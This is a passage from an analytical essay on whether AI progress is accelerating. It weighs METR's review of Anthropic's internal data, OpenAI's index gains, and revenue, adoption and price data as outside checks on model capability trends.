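A direct test is whether a company's models now improve faster than they used to. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's broader estimate was also about double, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate applies to well-defined tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025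 as the baseline.

Estimates had been rising for weeks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi traces them from at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

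METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, but it adds that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. He also argues that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals.

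OpenAI's data show a much smaller change. iXBT reports that the company's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, even though OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. The comparison probably understates any acceleration, because Epoch AI's period includes most of OpenAI's. The two indices also may not match exactly. Even so, such a small difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI assistance has already doubled progress at every leading company.

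The choice of tests may explain some of the difference. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agentic tasks, while maths drives more of the recent growth in Epoch AI's index. If so, Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at the work the company cares about most, while Epoch AI's broader index shows a smaller change.

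Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

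Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. Yet METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, since evidence of rapid acceleration also brings pressure to slow down. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models, and it has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that the report's staff survey provided little evidence.

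Even a real doubling might not last. If each five-point gain on an index makes research 10% faster, but the next five points require 30% more research, each gain takes about 18% longer than the one before. Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. METR, by contrast, saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

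## What revenue, usage and adoption add as outside checks

Revenue, usage and adoption are attractive outside checks on the capability trends because paying customers, like the Arena's voters, judge an AI model by their own needs and not by benchmark questions. They can also stop paying if the work is poor.

But sales change for reasons that have little to do with how good a model is. Customers respond to lower prices, advertising, and whether a model is built into software they already use. A shortage of chips can stop a company from serving willing customers, and investors' money can let it sell below cost. Firms also adopt slowly. If a firm takes nine months to approve and install a tool, its spending this year partly reflects what models could do last year.

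### The main series and their reliability

The best revenue figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, because US law makes a company liable for false statements in one. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second. Revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

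Most other figures are for annualized revenue, or "run rate", which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. According to company statements and press reports, Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $9 billion at the end. These figures are compatible with the much lower total in the company's prospectus. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), an article from a minor outlet, reports that the prospectus shows $5.0 billion of revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 together. If the run rate grew at a constant percentage rate during 2025, revenue for that year would have been about $3.6 billion. The prospectus as first filed left the run-rate figure blank.

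OpenAI's revenue run rate rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). The Business Times reported on 13 August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. On 29 September, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. If revenue kept growing as fast as it would have to grow to go from $40 billion to $70 billion in 47 days, it would increase more than seventyfold in a year, so the two reports probably differ in what they count or in how old their figures were. The $70 billion figure is too uncertain to use in a trend.

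OpenAI announced 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October, both by its own count. The number can't grow much more than tenfold from there, because that would already include nearly everyone alive.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). This is the only series here from a public statistical agency, but it counts a firm that tries a chatbot the same as one that runs hundreds of agents.

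| Series | Earlier | Later | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | $0.79 billion, April–June 2025 | $16.96 billion, July–September 2026 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, run rate | About $1 billion, start of 2025 | About $9 billion, end of 2025 | Company statements and press reports |
| OpenAI, run rate | $6 billion, 2024 | Over $20 billion, 2025 | Chief financial officer |
| OpenAI, run rate | Over $40 billion, August 2026 | Near $70 billion, September 2026 | Press; later figure from unnamed sources |
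| ChatGPT weekly users | 400 million, February 2025 | 800 million, October 2025 | Company announcements |
| US firms using AI | 18%, November 2025 | 22%, July 2026 | Census survey |

Adoption can keep rising for years without any improvement in AI. New products often spread along an S-shaped curve as people hear about them from one another. If the Census figure follows a logistic curve at its recent pace, it will reach 50% in late 2029. Adoption would be rising fastest then, even if nobody had released a better model since 2026.

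### Converting revenue into index points

The ECI rises by adding points while revenue grows by multiplying, so a comparison needs the logarithm of revenue:

points per tenfold growth = rise in ECI ÷ log₁₀(later revenue ÷ earlier revenue)

Epoch AI gives o1, the leading model at the end of 2024, a score of 142.7. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro led with 155.1, a rise of about 12 points. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew about ninefold over that year, equivalent to a tenfold increase for every 13 points. OpenAI's grew 3.3-fold, equivalent to a tenfold increase for every 23 points.

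But Anthropic's customers buy Anthropic's models, so the progress of those models may be a better comparison. Anthropic's best model scored 134.3 at the start of 2025 and 150.0 at the end, a gain of almost 16 points. OpenAI had the top model at both dates, so its figure is the same under this comparison.

| Revenue | Compared with | Growth in 2025 | ECI gain | Points per tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
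| Anthropic | Best model from any company | 9 times | 12 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Its own best model | 9 times | 16 | 16 |
| OpenAI | Its own best model | 3.3 times | 12 | 23 |

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, fitted a curve to the revenue of the leading AI company. In August 2026 it reported that revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, which is close to Anthropic's figures and far from OpenAI's. Forecasts depend heavily on which figure is used. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, revenue should grow 8.6-fold a year if each tenfold increase takes 15 points, but only fourfold if it takes 23.

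As with time horizons, a close fit to the ECI is weak evidence of a real link, because both series are rising anyway. For example, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. With the ECI rising 14 points a year, that spending grows tenfold for every 23 points, the same rate as OpenAI's revenue. This match does not show that the index measures spending on computing.

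The AI Futures Project doesn't rely on the fit alone, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of a company's computing power serves customers, and the relationship might not be exponential even if those stayed fixed. It therefore assumed that Anthropic's revenue run rate, which had grown about tenfold a year for several years, was now growing five- to sevenfold a year.

### A check from Anthropic's 2026 results

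Anthropic's quarterly results allow a better test because its revenue growth changed sharply during 2026. If revenue follows capability, the ECI should show a similar change. The table compares revenue with the average ECI of the company's best available model, weighted by the number of days each model held that position.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Average ECI of best model | Points per tenfold growth |
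|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | 153.0 | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 2.4 times | 157.6 | 12 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times | 162.5 | 29 |

The index rose by nearly the same amount each time, 4.6 points and then 4.9, but revenue growth slowed sharply. At 15 points per tenfold increase in revenue, predicted revenue was $9.5 billion in the second quarter, which was too low, and $24.5 billion in the third, which was much too high.

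Errors in the ECI don't explain all of this. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 points in the table, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. At the bottom of that interval, the conversion would still rise by half, from about 10 points per tenfold increase in the second quarter to about 15 in the third.

Anthropic's growth could have slowed even if its models were still becoming more useful. Customers may need longer than a quarter to make use of a better model, and the second quarter may have been unusually strong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported a return to an operating loss as well as slower growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. However, analysts who allow for a delay between better models and growth would need to fix its length beforehand, as with the conversion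 between the ECI and time horizons, or they could make almost any two series fit.

Computing supply also explains part of the longer rise. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure expenses rose 329%, to 4.3 times their previous level. Each dollar spent on computing therefore brought in about three times as much revenue. This could be because the models improved, because they became cheaper to run, or because Anthropic used a larger share of its computers for customers instead of research. The rest of the revenue growth corresponds to the 4.3-fold rise in spending, which required Anthropic to find more chips and data centres regardless of how capable its models were.

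### How falling prices change the picture

Revenue can understate growth in use when prices fall. Economists usually divide revenue by a price index to estimate growth in the quantity sold, but for AI the estimate depends heavily on which index they use.

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores and tests, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI is unsure whether they will last.

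*The Price of Intelligence* covers models across the whole market and adjusts their prices for capability:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β is the extra price that goes with extra capability, and the month effects show how the price of a given level of capability changes over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that followed the posted price of each existing model fell by only 7% a year. The two rates differ because sellers release better models at similar prices and rarely cut the prices of old ones.

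Both methods can be correct, because a buyer who needs only GPT-4's ability can switch to smaller and cheaper models, while a buyer who wants the best keeps paying about the same. But they imply very different growth in use. Anthropic's ninefold revenue growth in 2025 means that customers bought 15 times as much if its prices fell 40%, and 360 times as much if they fell 40-fold. Set against a 12-point rise in the ECI, use would have grown tenfold for every 10 points in the first case and every 5 in the second, while revenue grew tenfold for every 13. Neither price index covers exactly what Anthropic sold, so these figures illustrate the range and are not estimates.

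How quickly AI appears to be getting cheaper also depends on the period measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the whole decline in the index came in 2025, with half of it in February and September alone. The index rose slightly from January to July 2026, but the true change could easily be zero.

Even the direction of change in the price of a completed task depends on the method and the months covered. The estimated yearly change in the logarithm of the price is +0.31 from April 2025, +0.79 from September 2025 and −0.48 from March 2026. All three intervals include zero, and the paper's November revision withdraws an earlier result about the price per task. The main weakness is that the counts of tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies charge, come from a single measurement in summer 2026, so the paper had to assume that each model had always used that many tokens per task.

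The number of tokens used for the same task can vary. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive attempts at a coding problem typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and that using more tokens didn't make success more likely. If customers move from chatbots to agents that use ten times as many tokens per task, revenue can rise several times over even when prices fall and people complete no more tasks. Revenue then overstates the growth in useful work, whereas falling prices by themselves would make it understate that growth.

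### Whether money is the least bad measure

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that economic measures may still be the least bad summary of AI progress. A ten-point gain on an index has no obvious meaning outside the index. The extra amount that people pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Lewis also notes that it is hard to say why anyone should care about an ECI of 300, whereas a doubling of unemployment obviously matters.

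One of Lewis's own objections is that some demand may be subsidized. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. In the second quarter of 2025, The Tribune reports, its operating margin was −152%, meaning it spent about $2.52 for every dollar it earned. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss was only 3% of revenue. Selling below cost therefore can't explain most of its recent revenue, though it could have helped to win customers earlier. Some of those customers may also be start-ups that pay with investors' money, which the accounts don't show.

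Circular financing can also inflate revenue. If a cloud company invests in an AI developer and the developer uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers, the cloud company's AI revenue rises before any outside customer has paid for anything. This mostly affects sales of chips and computing, so revenue from ordinary businesses that use AI in their work is a better guide.

Markets can also turn a small advantage into a large difference in sales. Lewis gives the example of footballers, whose earnings and trophies differ far more than their running speed or the power of their shots. If two models cost the same and one is slightly better at coding, most programmers may choose the better one, and its maker's revenue could grow many times over after only a small gain in capability. Anthropic's much faster growth in 2025 may partly reflect such an advantage, since its models were strong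 at agentic coding.

Competition can make revenue understate the benefit of AI. Suppose a model saves a customer $100 of work and a nearly identical rival costs $1. The customer won't pay much more than $1. If both models improve and the saving rises to $200, the price may stay at $1, in which case revenue would not reflect the extra $100. Revenue is therefore usually a poor guide to total benefit, even when every sale is genuine.

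Company valuations are even less suitable, because they depend on expectations about the future and can fall without a company's models getting any worse. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after learning more about its finances.

I think Lewis is right if the question is how much AI matters to the economy. Revenue measures this in units people already understand, but it is much less useful for deciding whether capability doubled in four months or seven, because prices, supply and competition can each change revenue by more than the difference between those rates.

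### Market data that would tell us more

Total revenue mixes all these causes. Records of what the same customers do when a new model appears would separate some of them. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900% in September 2026. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much, so the growth didn't come only from new customers trying the product once. But a firm would also spend nine times as much if it gave the same tool to nine times as many employees, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the increase was due to better models.

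Switching would be more informative. Many software developers can change models by editing one line of code, and some marketplaces publish how much each model is used. Researchers could compare two models, A and B, with a standard formula for consumer choice:

log(use of A ÷ use of B) = a × (ECI of A − ECI of B) − b × log(price of A ÷ price of B)

The number a measures how strongly customers respond to capability, and b measures how strongly they respond to price. If a is 0.1 and b is 2, a model with a lead of 7.5 ECI points, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, would get about 2.1 times as much use at the same price. If it cost about 45% more, customers would use the two equally. Researchers could also use the formula to test whether ECI points are equal steps, at least in what buyers will pay. They would estimate a and b from one set of releases, then check whether the formula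 predicted how customers divided their spending after later ones. If it did, a point would be worth about the same percentage each time.

A study of usage after model releases would have to wait a few weeks after each release, since people try new models out of curiosity. It should also leave out customers whose software changes models automatically, and periods when a company limits use because it lacks computing power. Posted prices can't replace this kind of study, because the price trend can depend on which benchmarks are used to measure capability. *The Price of Intelligence* found that, under one treatment of measurement error, the extra price for a more capable model roughly halved over the period. Removing six possibly contaminated benchmarks from the set that links old and new tests made the premium rise instead. The two versions ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation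 of 0.998, but spaced them differently.

Data on which tasks customers use AI for would help to check time horizons. If models can handle longer work, customers should start paying to use them for jobs that used to take a person a day, and continue after the first few attempts. AI companies could publish the share of repeat spending that goes to tasks of each length, using a fixed sample of customers and a fixed method for estimating how long a person would need. If those shares stayed the same while measured horizons doubled several times, then either customers are slow to change or the longer horizons have little practical use. Comparing firms that adopted AI early with later adopters could separate these explanations, because the early adopters have had more time to adjust.
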